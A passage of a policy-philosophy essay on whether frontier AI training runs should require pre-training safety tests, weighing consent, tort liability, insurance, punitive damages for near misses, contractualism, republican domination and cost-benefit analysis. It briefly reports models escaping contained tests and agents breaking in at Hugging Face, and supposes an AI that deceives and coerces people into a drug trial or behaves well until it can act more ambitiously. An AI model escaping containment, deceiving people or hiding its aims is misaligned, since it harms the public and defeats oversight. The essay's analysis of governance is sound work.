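Under a naive version of the scheme, the company behind the sample run would send each American 29 cents. That sum equals the average expected loss, but it isn't what people would charge. Suppose the trillion dollars stood for 100,000 deaths, valued at $10 million each. The company would be asking each person to accept a 1 in 34 million chance of death for 29 cents. Many would agree without much thought. Others would ask for a share of the profits, as they are entitled to do under Nozick's idea of market compensation, and some would refuse at any price. Rothbard describes farmers so attached to their orchards that no payment would make up for the damage, and people are at least as attached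 to their lives.

Because the company needs everyone's agreement, a few holdouts can prevent a deal. If one person in a thousand insisted on $10,000, paying them would cost $3.4 billion, which is more than the run is worth. Just contacting everyone, at a dollar per person, would cost more than three times the expected loss. And the 340 million don't include people in the rest of the world, who would also bear the risk of a global accident. Requiring willing consent would therefore effectively ban frontier training, even runs that nearly everyone would welcome.

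Officials could avoid the holdouts by setting a price, but they would need a figure for the risk. One critic took a forecast of a 0.38% chance that AI destroys humanity before 2100, valued the world at twenty times its yearly output, and calculated a premium of about $100 billion a year for the AI companies. Under the same formula, anyone whose activity had a 1 in 25 million chance of ending the world would pay a million dollars a year. Such estimates are very uncertain, and critics with libertarian sympathies object that an official choosing between them would be punishing companies for harm that had not occurred. The official could also use this power against any unpopular activity by inventing a cost to others.

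Soares would let developers pay partly with a share of the future wealth their models create, which opens a loophole. A company that had planned to give humanity 90% of that wealth could offer 91% and call the difference its premium. On paper, that one percent might exceed any premium, but the company would have paid nothing up front and the danger would be the same. If developers couldn't pay this way, however, the price could rule out projects whose likely benefits far exceed their risks. The proposal is more useful as a way to think about what developers owe the public than as a rule for deciding which training runs may proceed.

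### Libertarian grounds for a training gate

A libertarian can support mandatory testing before training by accepting that a serious enough risk violates people's rights before anyone is hurt. The state then acts as those people's agent in self-defence and needs no wider power to promote the general good. This argument supports requiring developers to undergo testing at their own expense, and refusing permission for a particular training run when the evidence shows that it is seriously dangerous. It does not justify stopping a run because the model would be unpopular or would put people out of work.

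The firm's inability to pay is a second ground for requiring the test. It is easier to apply, because comparing $50 billion with $1 trillion doesn't require knowing how likely the accident is. But a state that relied on this ground alone would have to let a company with enough insurance skip the test. It would also have to explain why it lets other people take risks they couldn't pay for, such as driving with modest insurance.

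Rothbard's premises rule out both kinds of testing requirement. If only an overt physical invasion can justify force, the state must wait until an attack has begun, and a better test would change that only if it proved that an attack was imminent. Anarchists also object that no state has a right to license anybody. By contrast, requiring everyone's actual consent would forbid the training run even if the model passed.

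The overt-act rule is the most serious obstacle, but few people could accept all its implications. Under the rule, police could not stop a drunk driver who has not yet swerved, because the driver has invaded nobody's property. A libertarian who would let the police stop that driver accepts force against risk alone, and so has no objection in principle to stopping a dangerous training run. That libertarian can still oppose a particular testing requirement by arguing that the risk is too small or, as the economist Friedrich Hayek might have done, that officials know too little to judge it.

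## Liability after the fact as an alternative to testing

People who think officials know too little to judge a training run often prefer to let developers train whatever they like and have the courts make them pay for any damage. Anthropic's policy team leaned toward this approach in 2024, when it asked California's lawmakers to focus SB 1047 "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", as the law professor Gabriel Weil reports in *Your AI Breaks It?*. The approach is attractive because courts can examine an accident that has already happened and don't have to predict it, as a regulator must.

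### Negligence and strict liability

Suits of this kind belong to tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Under its ordinary rule, negligence, injured people must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that the rule already applies to accidents during development in the United States. In one hypothetical case, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company would plausibly be liable if its containment was careless. Courts also treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, so a testing law would make it easier to sue a developer that skipped the test.

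However, courts applying negligence law rarely examine the decision to train. Weil points out that after a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have trained the model at all. A company that runs all the usual tests can therefore owe nothing for an accident, even if those tests are poor.

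Strict liability makes defendants pay for harm they cause however careful they were. Courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In deciding what else qualifies, judges consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Frontier training could plausibly qualify, since few companies do it and nobody knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. But its social value counts against strict liability, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts seldom add new activities to the category, so a legislature would probably have to do it. Weil favours strict liability partly because a company that must pay even after following best practice has a reason to research better safety methods.

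### Shavell's four factors

The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to administer.

Liability usually makes better use of what companies know, because a company that expects to pay for harm can fit its precautions to its own circumstances, while a regulator must often set one standard for everyone. AI developers know more about their models than officials do, but this advantage is smaller than in most industries because the developers' own knowledge is limited. METR found that even Anthropic's detailed report could not rule out misalignment. Some precautions are also simple enough for a regulator to require, such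 as cutting test systems off from the internet. Weil expects developers to adopt the obvious precautions anyway if they will be liable for the harm, but OpenAI and Anthropic already faced possible tort suits in 2026, and their models still got out of badly contained tests.

The ability to pay matters most for catastrophes. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows why. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, and h the harm. Society is best off when the firm minimises

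x + p(x) × h

A firm that cares only about money will instead minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that the victims sue, y is the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. In the sample run, the expected harm is $100 million. The firm has only $50 billion in assets, so even if a suit is certain, its expected payment is $5 million and its incentive to take care is a twentieth of what it should be.

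Suppose further checks could clear every false alarm at no cost. The $20 million test would then prevent 80% of the expected harm. That reduction is worth $80 million to society but only $4 million to the firm, so a firm concerned only with its own liability would not buy the test. It would need $250 billion in assets before the test paid for itself.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that limited assets are the main problem. Owners also stand to lose future profits if their company fails, so they may be more careful than its present assets suggest. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against an accident, because the race for market share matters more to them. Trout also found that in mid-2025 the largest technology companies could easily have survived a $20 billion judgment,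 though many AI start-ups could not. None of those companies could have paid $1 trillion. Trout's point about the race is sound, but it further weakens the case for liability, since a chief executive who ignores a remote disaster will probably ignore a remote lawsuit too. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a related danger, that the companies moving fastest will be those that most underestimate their own risk. A testing requirement would apply to these companies even if they believed their risk was low.

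A developer may also never be sued. If a criminal uses an AI model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. The same would be true if someone stole a model during training and used it a year later in another country. Even when victims know whom to sue, judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they think full liability would be unfair. In the sample run, a 50% chance of being sued would halve the developer's expected payment again, to $2.5 million. The break-in at Hugging Face was easier to trace, but it involved one identifiable victim and a developer that investigated.

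Liability is in principle cheaper to administer than testing, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors must check safe and dangerous projects alike. But lawsuits are expensive. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reports that roughly half of what American defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. A regulator would also have few projects to inspect, because there are only a few frontier developers.

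In Shavell's example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm, and the regulator can't tell the firms apart. Without liability, the best regulation requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. The table compares that rule with liability for firms with different assets.

| Firm's assets | Chance of suit | Better method if used alone | Best required spending if used together |
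|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

For the richer firms in the model, the best policy combines liability with a safety rule. The regulator can set a lower minimum because the threat of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous firms to take more precautions than the rule requires. For the poorest firms, liability adds nothing to the rule, even though they could pay for more than half of the worst accident. The firm in the sample run could pay for only a twentieth. The model assumes that the regulator knows the average harm and how much each precaution helps, and nobody knows either for frontier training.

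### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. He would charge companies for that risk earlier, when their AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Courts would do this by adding punitive damages to the compensation for the injury itself.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a risky drug trial. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim would therefore receive another $20 million. The general formula, which Weil sets out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is

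S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the victim's share of the punitive damages, and N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the victim's compensation, and CT is the total expected compensation for all victims. EP measures how much preventing this type of injury would also reduce the risk of disaster, and EA is the average of EP across all injuries. In the drug trial, the last fraction is 1 and each victim's share is a hundredth of $2 billion.

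American courts would not make this award today. They usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they distrust awards many times larger than the compensation. This one would be 200 times the compensation. Legislators could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. The limit on the size of awards is harder to remove, because it rests partly on the due process clause of the Constitution, which an ordinary statute can't override. Weil's method also depends on a near miss happening first.

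If near misses occurred once in every 500 runs like the sample run, or twenty times for every accident, a $50 billion award for each would cost the firm the full $100 million per run on average. With only ten near misses per accident, each award would have to be $100 billion, twice what the firm has. Weil gives the same limit in general terms. The method can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten.

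The break-ins of 2026 suggest that small failures are not rare. But the most worrying models may produce none. Weil acknowledges that a model with a better grasp of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to do something more ambitious. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that companies could spend their money on preventing embarrassing small failures without making a disaster any less likely. He answers that juries should give heavy weight to the link between the injury and the larger danger. That link, EP in the formula, may be the hardest term to estimate.

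Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risks, and are worse placed to do so because they decide before anything has gone wrong. He also says in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that juries need only be right on average, since companies respond to what they expect to pay. This argument is weaker when an award could exceed what a company can pay. Suppose the correct award is $40 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $70 billion. The average is correct, but a firm with $50 billion can pay only $50 billion of the larger award, so it expects to pay $30 billion.

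The jury would also need evidence of how much risk a reasonable developer should have expected when training or deploying the model. Weil suggests using model evaluations for this, so his alternative to testing works much better if someone has already tested the model. But companies may prefer not to know about a danger, because a record of it could help plaintiffs in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could respond by requiring companies to investigate and document their risks.

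Some disasters would leave no court to award damages. Near-miss damages are meant to make developers pay for these risks in advance, but they fail if the disaster comes before any near miss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes a deposit instead. In its model of a race to build advanced AI, a catastrophe would ruin the leader and the follower equally, so fear of it gives neither a reason to let the other go first. The leader would therefore have to hand a large sum to an independent custodian before deployment, and would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. The penalty would not depend on a court surviving the disaster, but the scheme makes a safety check compulsory, so it is a testing requirement backed by a very large fine.

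### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could increase the amount a company is able to pay and give an insurer a financial reason to check its precautions. Weil would require coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and his *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) extends the requirement to training. A developer that could neither persuade an insurer nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not go ahead, so requiring coverage for training would let insurers decide who may train a model.

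The problem is the size of the policies. Weil told AXRP that they tend to stop at around $10 billion, and Trout puts the commercial limit at no more than $20 billion. If the firm in the sample run had to buy $20 billion of cover on top of its own assets, the firm and its insurer together could pay $70 billion. Their expected payment would rise from $5 million to $7 million, of which the insurer's share would be $2 million. Insisting on the $20 million test would save the insurer only $1.6 million, so it wouldn't do so. If it put the chance of an accident at 1 in 100, its expected loss would be $200 million and it would insist on the test.

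An insurer might refuse to offer coverage at all. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on long-standing criteria for insurable risks, including a probability that insurers can assess and a limit on the worst loss. A catastrophe caused by training meets neither criterion. Trout says ordinary business policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts or the failure of critical infrastructure, and concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against AI catastrophes.

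Trout, who works for an AI insurer, proposes a narrow insurance mandate that covers only catastrophes and a few large developers. It would encourage them to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. This insurer could pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund because rivals would also benefit. This is the best argument for the mandate, and it holds even if the insurance doesn't cover the whole loss. But insurance also makes policyholders less careful, since someone else will pay, and van der Merwe and colleagues cite doubts about how closely insurers supervise their customers.

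Some schemes combine compulsory insurance with a cap on what the company owes, as American law does for nuclear power. Weil opposes copying this for AI because the public would bear any losses above the cap, which developers already have too little reason to prevent.

### Ball's exchange of certification for protection

Under Dean Ball's proposal, a developer could choose to have a private body, licensed by the government, certify that it meets safety and security standards, with an audit every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm that users caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government revoked a certifier's licence, every developer that relied on that certifier would also lose protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

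Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company over a swindler's call, and he argues that a company selling something as general as intelligence could foresee almost any misuse. He also fears that juries without technical knowledge would write the first safety standards, and that victims would sue the richest company rather than the most culpable. Suing the developer may not improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that, under one assumption, a developer made liable for accidents raises the fees it charges the businesses that use its model, and nobody spends more on precautions.

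Offering liability protection in exchange for certification does little to address training. Under Ball's proposal, certified developers would remain fully liable for their own use of a model, including one that escapes from a test. That is the right place to keep liability, but it means that joining protects developers only from liability for risks that arise after release. A developer that sells nothing has no reason to join, and neither does a reckless one that doesn't fear being sued. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that legal shields reduce the incentive to do more than the standard requires, which is a serious drawback while the standards are still primitive. Ball's variant that removes protection above a certain level of damage, such as $500 million, would help with large accidents if the company could pay for them.

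### Where liability can replace testing

Liability is enough when victims can trace the harm to the developer, and the developer can pay for it and is the best judge of how to prevent it. Much of the damage from break-ins like those of 2026 meets these conditions. If a model deletes another company's records during a test, the developer can restore them or pay for the loss, and the state doesn't need to approve the training run to make that happen.

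When an accident could cause more harm than a developer could pay for, the state has to act beforehand or accept the risk. Requiring tests is one way to act beforehand, and liability should remain in force alongside it. If passing a compulsory test gave no immunity, a company that knew of a danger the test had missed would still have a reason to fix it. The regulator could then keep the requirement modest, as in Shavell's example, at least for harms a company can afford to compensate. Weil wants liability at the centre of AI law, but he would consider approval regulation like that for drugs if warning shots turn out to be rare.

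## Consent, fairness and freedom from arbitrary power

Courts can make a developer compensate the people it has injured, but only after it has exposed them to a risk that nobody asked them to accept. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers. Häggström calls for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't conclude that developers need everyone's informed consent, as surgeons need their patients', because giving every person a veto would stop any project that affected many people.

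No country has held such an election. Several political theories therefore replace actual consent with justification. Under these theories, a rule may bind people who never agreed to it, as long as its defenders could justify it to each of them.

### Judging a risk beforehand or afterwards

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known contractualist version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an action is wrong if it would be disallowed by any principles that no one could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) explains two limits on what counts as reasonable. Objections must come from individuals, so a million small complaints never add up to a large one. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Killing one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort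 is therefore wrong, because his complaint is stronger than any of theirs.

Contractualists disagree about which complaints to compare when nobody knows who will be hurt. On the ex ante view, each person's complaint depends on their prospects before the action, so a possible death counts for less the less likely it is. On the ex post view, the complaint of whoever will end up worst off counts in full, even if nobody can yet say who that will be.

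Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in "Contractualism and Social Risk" with an example that Rüger (2018) examines in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the first only 8. Anyone choosing for the sake of a single child would pick the second, and the same reasoning applies to every child. But the second vaccine would leave about 1,000 children dead. On the ex post view, the first vaccine is better because death is a worse burden than a paralysed leg.

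Rüger thinks the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at the one box with weak glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, disfiguring those hostages and reducing the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, every contractualist will say you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box, so killing whoever is there leaves each with an expected value of about 9.62, against 9.52 for the other option. The ex ante view then implies that you should let that person die, although not knowing who it is doesn't make the death less serious. This should worry anyone who applies the view to AI, because a developer hardly ever knows whom an accident would hurt.

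The ex post view has the opposite fault and seems to forbid air travel, because debris from aircraft will sooner or later injure somebody on the ground. Rüger notes that Scanlon himself later changed his position and credited Frick. Endörfer tries to defend the ex post view by adding compensation. In his example, ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one in a million chance of injury, and a farmer called Jeb loses an arm to falling debris. If $500,000 would make up for the loss, a rule that guaranteed Jeb that sum could be acceptable to him. The ex ante view gives no reason to prefer this rule to paying everyone 50 cents in advance and giving Jeb nothing more, which Endörfer calls callous.

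### Two verdicts on training

Suppose again that the accident in the sample run would kill 100,000 of 340 million Americans, so that each has a 1 in 34 million chance of dying. On the ex ante view, that risk gives each person only a very weak complaint, and a patient waiting for a drug that the model might help to discover could easily have a stronger one. The view may not support the test at all. Leaving false alarms aside, the test would reduce each person's expected loss by about 24 cents. If a million shareholders bore its $20 million cost, each would lose $20. Each shareholder would then have a stronger complaint than any member of the public, even though the test would prevent $80 million of expected loss. If 200 million customers shared the cost instead, each would pay 10 cents and the view would support the test. It is hard to believe that the public's claim to protection depends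 on how many people own the company.

The ex post view depends on whether a death is foreseeable, which for Endörfer means that the chance of at least one person dying is close to 1. If each American's risk were independent, as with falling debris, ten people would die on average and at least one death would be almost certain. But Curran (2025) points out in *Longtermism and aggregation* that an AI catastrophe would probably kill a great many people or nobody. In the sample run, the chance that anyone dies is 1 in 10,000. Endörfer allows that complaints might count for less on the ex post view when no harm is foreseeable, so the risk of catastrophe could be easier to justify than ten scattered deaths.

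A contractualist can avoid this result by judging the whole practice of frontier training, since Scanlon's test concerns principles for regulating behaviour in general. If one run in 100 were dangerous and developers carried out twenty a year, the chance of at least one accident would pass 50% within four years and 90% within twelve. An ex post contractualist would then have strong grounds to forbid untested training, especially since the company could not compensate the victims. An ex ante contractualist might still allow each run, because each person's chance of dying from it would be only 1 in 340,000. Safety testing would not fully remove the ex post contractualist's objection, because even if it stopped 80% of dangerous runs, the chance of an accident would still pass 50% in about seventeen years.

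Steuwer proposes a third view in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, which discounts complaints for objective chance but not for mere ignorance. A planned run's data and methods may already determine whether it is dangerous. If so, the figure of 1 in 10,000 mostly reflects what people don't know, and would do little to weaken the complaints of those whom a dangerous run would kill. Steuwer's view is an attractive answer to the hostage case, but it gives regulators little practical help because they must decide before they know which runs are dangerous.

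In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015), the legal scholar Barbara Fried doubts that any version works. She argues that many contractualist principles amount to aggregation, and that the rest would forbid nearly all ordinary conduct. Endörfer's reply, that compensation can make ordinary risks acceptable, works for harms that money can repair but not for 100,000 deaths. Contractualists can more easily justify precautions that burden each person very little, such as cutting test systems off from the internet, because people exposed to a risk can reasonably reject a rule that leaves it higher than the benefit requires.

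### Hansson's fair system of risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks when others may override it. According to *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022), he thinks exposing someone to risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Exposing people who will never train a model can meet this condition if they gain enough from the models that others train.

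Many people probably gain more from frontier training than they risk. In the sample run each American's expected loss is 29 cents, and anyone who uses the finished model for work or medical advice could easily gain more than that. But Hansson's condition must hold for each exposed person, not just on average. A translator who loses her job to the model bears the same risk as the people who benefit most from it, and a farmer who never uses it may get nothing in return. Häggström expects upheaval throughout the labour market even if AI causes no catastrophe. Frontier training therefore doesn't clearly meet Hansson's condition today, though taxes or cheap access could spread the benefits more widely.

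Some defenders of continued AI development point to a benefit that everyone would share. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because at 2% per release, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. And if slower or better-tested development would bring the same benefit, people gain nothing from being exposed to the extra risk.

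Critics can fairly object that the answer depends on how large a system one considers. Nearly everyone gains from modern technology as a whole, but few people gain from any single training run. It is most useful to compare sets of rules that a legislature could adopt. If people exposed to the risk would be better off under rules that include a test, a system without one doesn't work to their advantage as well as it could. This reading favours modest safeguards, but not a ban that would deprive the same people of benefits that outweigh the risk.

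### Coercion based on disputed estimates

The American philosopher John Rawls argued that people who reason carefully and in good faith still reach different conclusions, for reasons he called the burdens of judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes such disagreement as a normal result of human reasoning under reasonably favourable conditions, not merely of prejudice or self-interest. Liberals in this tradition conclude that the state may act only if it can justify its action to all reasonable people. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, connect this principle with uncertainty about morality itself.

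*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel 2022) applies Rawls to AI that influences society's main institutions, and argues that such systems must meet a standard of public justification. A state that requires safety testing before training must justify its own coercion, to the developer as well as to the public. Rawls thought officials deciding fundamental questions should rely on common sense and uncontroversial science, but estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are very controversial. Häggström puts the current risk of extinction in double-digit percentages, and many reasonable people think that is far too high.

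A dispute over whether training is dangerous does not oblige the state to leave it alone, although a developer could argue that it does. The safety of training is also disputed, and a state that permits training on the assumption that it is safe asks the public to live with a contested judgement. The liberal presumption in favour of liberty is weaker here because the liberty at stake is the freedom to endanger strangers.

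The disagreement also matters less for some measures than for others. Leaving false alarms aside, the sample run's $20 million test is worth its cost to anyone who puts the chance of an accident above 1 in 40,000. Cancelling the run would destroy $2 billion in value, so it is worthwhile only to someone who puts the chance above 1 in 500. People whose estimates fall between those figures can agree on the test even if they disagree about almost everything else. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million can still object, and public justification offers no simple way to overrule such an objection if it is reasonable.

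Citizens may reasonably distrust the lower estimates. Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for people outside a field, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk. But popular fear is as weak a basis here as it was in Nozick's argument. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, which found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Rawls's principle concerns the reasons people could accept, not how worried they are.

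Rawls also imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, and thought they would follow the maximin rule, which favours the option with the best worst outcome. *Existential risk and equal political liberty* argues that these people would care greatly about existential risk, and would reject democracy as a requirement of justice because democracies may not always minimise that risk. The paper recommends political experimentation instead. But it also holds that nobody knows which political system would reduce the risk most, so it gives little support for handing decisions about training to unelected experts.

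### Equal freedom under a common rule

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who defends Immanuel Kant's political theory in *Force and Freedom* (2009), thinks the state should protect each person's independence from the choices of others. He imagines an intruder who naps in your bed while you are out and leaves everything spotless. The intruder does you no harm but still wrongs you by using what is yours for purposes you didn't choose. The state may use force against such conduct because doing so removes an obstacle to freedom.

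This explains very well what was wrong with the break-in at Hugging Face, and would even if the agents had left no trace. It fits training less well, because a developer that runs calculations on its own computers uses nobody else's property. Ripstein's earlier *Equality, Responsibility, and the Law* (1999) is more useful for risks. It argues that the legal standard of reasonable care should protect everyone's liberty and security on equal terms, so nobody may set that standard according to their own interests. A developer that decides for itself how much danger strangers must accept is setting the standard in this way.

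Equal freedom doesn't determine how much risk is too much. A rule that allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster and one that allowed a 1 in a million chance could both apply equally to everyone. Kantians answer that this is why people need a state. If reason alone can't set the standard, no private person has the authority to impose a preferred answer on everyone else, but a legislature acting for all of them does. This is a good argument for public standards over voluntary ones, but the legislature still needs another basis for choosing the acceptable level of risk.

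### Developers and officials as masters

Republican philosophers object to the developer's power even if the developer never causes an accident. Philip Pettit, the leading republican philosopher, holds that one person dominates others if he has the power to interfere in their choices and they don't control that power. His standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree because the master could change his mind. Maheshwari and Nyholm identify two signs of such power: its holder can use it at will and with impunity.

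They apply the idea to Chandler, Arizona, where Google tested self-driving cars on public streets. Companies had moved tests to Arizona from states with stricter rules, and no law required them to consult residents. After one of the cars nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, his family complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be "part of their beta test". Most residents came to no harm, but their safety depended on decisions they had no say in.

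Frontier training puts the public in a similar position. Anthropic may have made people safer when it delayed a training run in 2026, but their safety depended on the company's judgement. Even under California's SB 53, a large developer writes the safety framework it must follow. Courts and regulators can punish companies for ordinary damage, so companies can reply that they do not act with impunity. That reply fails for an accident too large for the firm to pay for, which means legal accountability is weakest for the accidents that would harm the public most. *Digital Domination* (2025), which is mainly about AI's influence on thought and elections, adds that governments struggle to hold technology companies to account because they work across borders and innovate quickly.

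This argument doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, since people can object to being at a company's mercy even if the danger is small. It also explains why money may not settle the complaint. Maria Paola Ferretti, another philosopher of risk, suggests compensating people with new options that increase their overall freedom. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that people compensated this way may remain just as dependent as before. They would add to Hansson's principle the condition that a system of risk-taking is acceptable only if it does not involve domination.

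The argument seems to rule out too much. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park also decides, without asking, to put strangers at slight risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is only one reason against an activity and that the benefits of ordinary pastimes outweigh it. But they also write that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever its benefits. These claims are consistent only because domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes. A frisbee thrower has very little power over strangers because they can walk away, which nobody can do in a global accident.

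An official who could stop any training run for any reason, or delay an application indefinitely, would dominate developers in the same way, even without using that power. An official who could excuse a favoured company from the test would dominate the public, whose safety would then depend on the official's goodwill. Republicans would therefore want published criteria, written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal. They would let companies challenge refusals and let the people exposed to the risk challenge approvals.

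In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit asks whether people who lose out from a public decision could regard it as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile will. By that standard, citizens can control a regulator even though each has only one vote among many millions and won't always get their way. A company whose safe training run fails an imperfect test could accept that as bad luck if every competitor faced the same test and the company could ask for a retest. It could hardly do so if officials had chosen the test with that company in mind.

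### People without a vote

A global accident would threaten about eight billion people, roughly 4% of them American. An American election, however well informed, can't provide the collective consent that Häggström wants from the other 96%. Contractualism at least gives foreigners' complaints the same weight as citizens'. Hansson's principle may protect them even more, because someone in a country where the company doesn't sell its model could bear the risk without getting the benefits.

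International law may give foreigners some help. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a duty to regulate AI on the human right to life. It notes that the prohibition on taking life directly binds only agents of the state, so a claim about a private developer must rest on the state's duty to protect people from others. But states owe human rights duties mainly to people within their jurisdiction, so it is harder for someone in Kenya to demand that the United States test a Californian model.

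Future people can't vote or complain, and contractualists disagree about how much they can claim. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, imagines having to either fire a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person or destroy an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box, because contractualists owe justification to actual people and the box may be empty. If an AI accident left a damaged world, the people living in it in 2150 would have a complaint, but extinction would leave nobody to have one. This leads to the uncomfortable conclusion that future people would give contractualists a reason to prevent the lesser disaster but not the greater one.

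Curran reaches a similarly sceptical conclusion with a different argument. She imagines a philanthropist who can either save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that would halve a one in a million risk of death for 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives on average, but each person would benefit only slightly, so Curran argues that anyone who refuses to add up small claims must save the ten. She thinks people in the far future usually have equally weak claims to help. However, her argument is about whom to help, and a developer that creates a new danger is doing more than failing to help.

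Häggström thinks we don't need to consider the distant future, because an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone alive today. That reasoning works for extinction but not for damage that builds up slowly and falls mainly on later generations. Foreigners are easier to protect than future people, because they already exist and can speak for themselves. Congress could require a regulator to give deaths abroad the same weight as deaths at home and to hear objections from other governments before approving a training run, but foreigners' safety would still depend on a legislature they can't vote out.

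## Weighing costs, precaution and risk-based regulation

Telling a regulator to count deaths abroad as heavily as deaths at home is useful only if the regulator adds up harms and benefits. Consequentialists base their case on such sums, which contractualists and rights theorists distrust. The usual method is cost-benefit analysis, which American presidents since Ronald Reagan have required federal agencies to carry out before issuing major rules.

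In a cost-benefit analysis, the analyst lists a rule's effects, puts a price on each, multiplies the uncertain ones by their probability, and supports the rule if the gains exceed the losses. Deaths are priced too. If workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed each year, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for each expected death. Economists take that as the value of preventing one death, and American agencies use figures of about this size.

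### The sum for the sample run

For a testing requirement that stops every run that fails, the calculation is

net benefit = p × d × H − c − (1 − p) × f × V

Here p is the chance that a run is dangerous, d is the share of dangerous runs the test catches, H is the harm from an accident, and c is the cost of the test. The last term is the cost of false alarms, where f is the share of safe runs that fail the test and V is the value lost when the state stops a safe run. In the sample run, the test averts $80 million of expected harm and costs $20 million, but false alarms cost another $100 million. The requirement therefore loses $40 million per run, and a cost-benefit analyst would reject it.

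The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. All amounts are averages per run, in millions of dollars.

| Case | Harm averted | Cost of testing | Lost to false alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample run | 80 | 20 | 100 | −40 |
| Test catches every dangerous run | 100 | 20 | 100 | −20 |
| Test costs nothing | 80 | 0 | 100 | −20 |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 80 | 20 | 20 | +40 |
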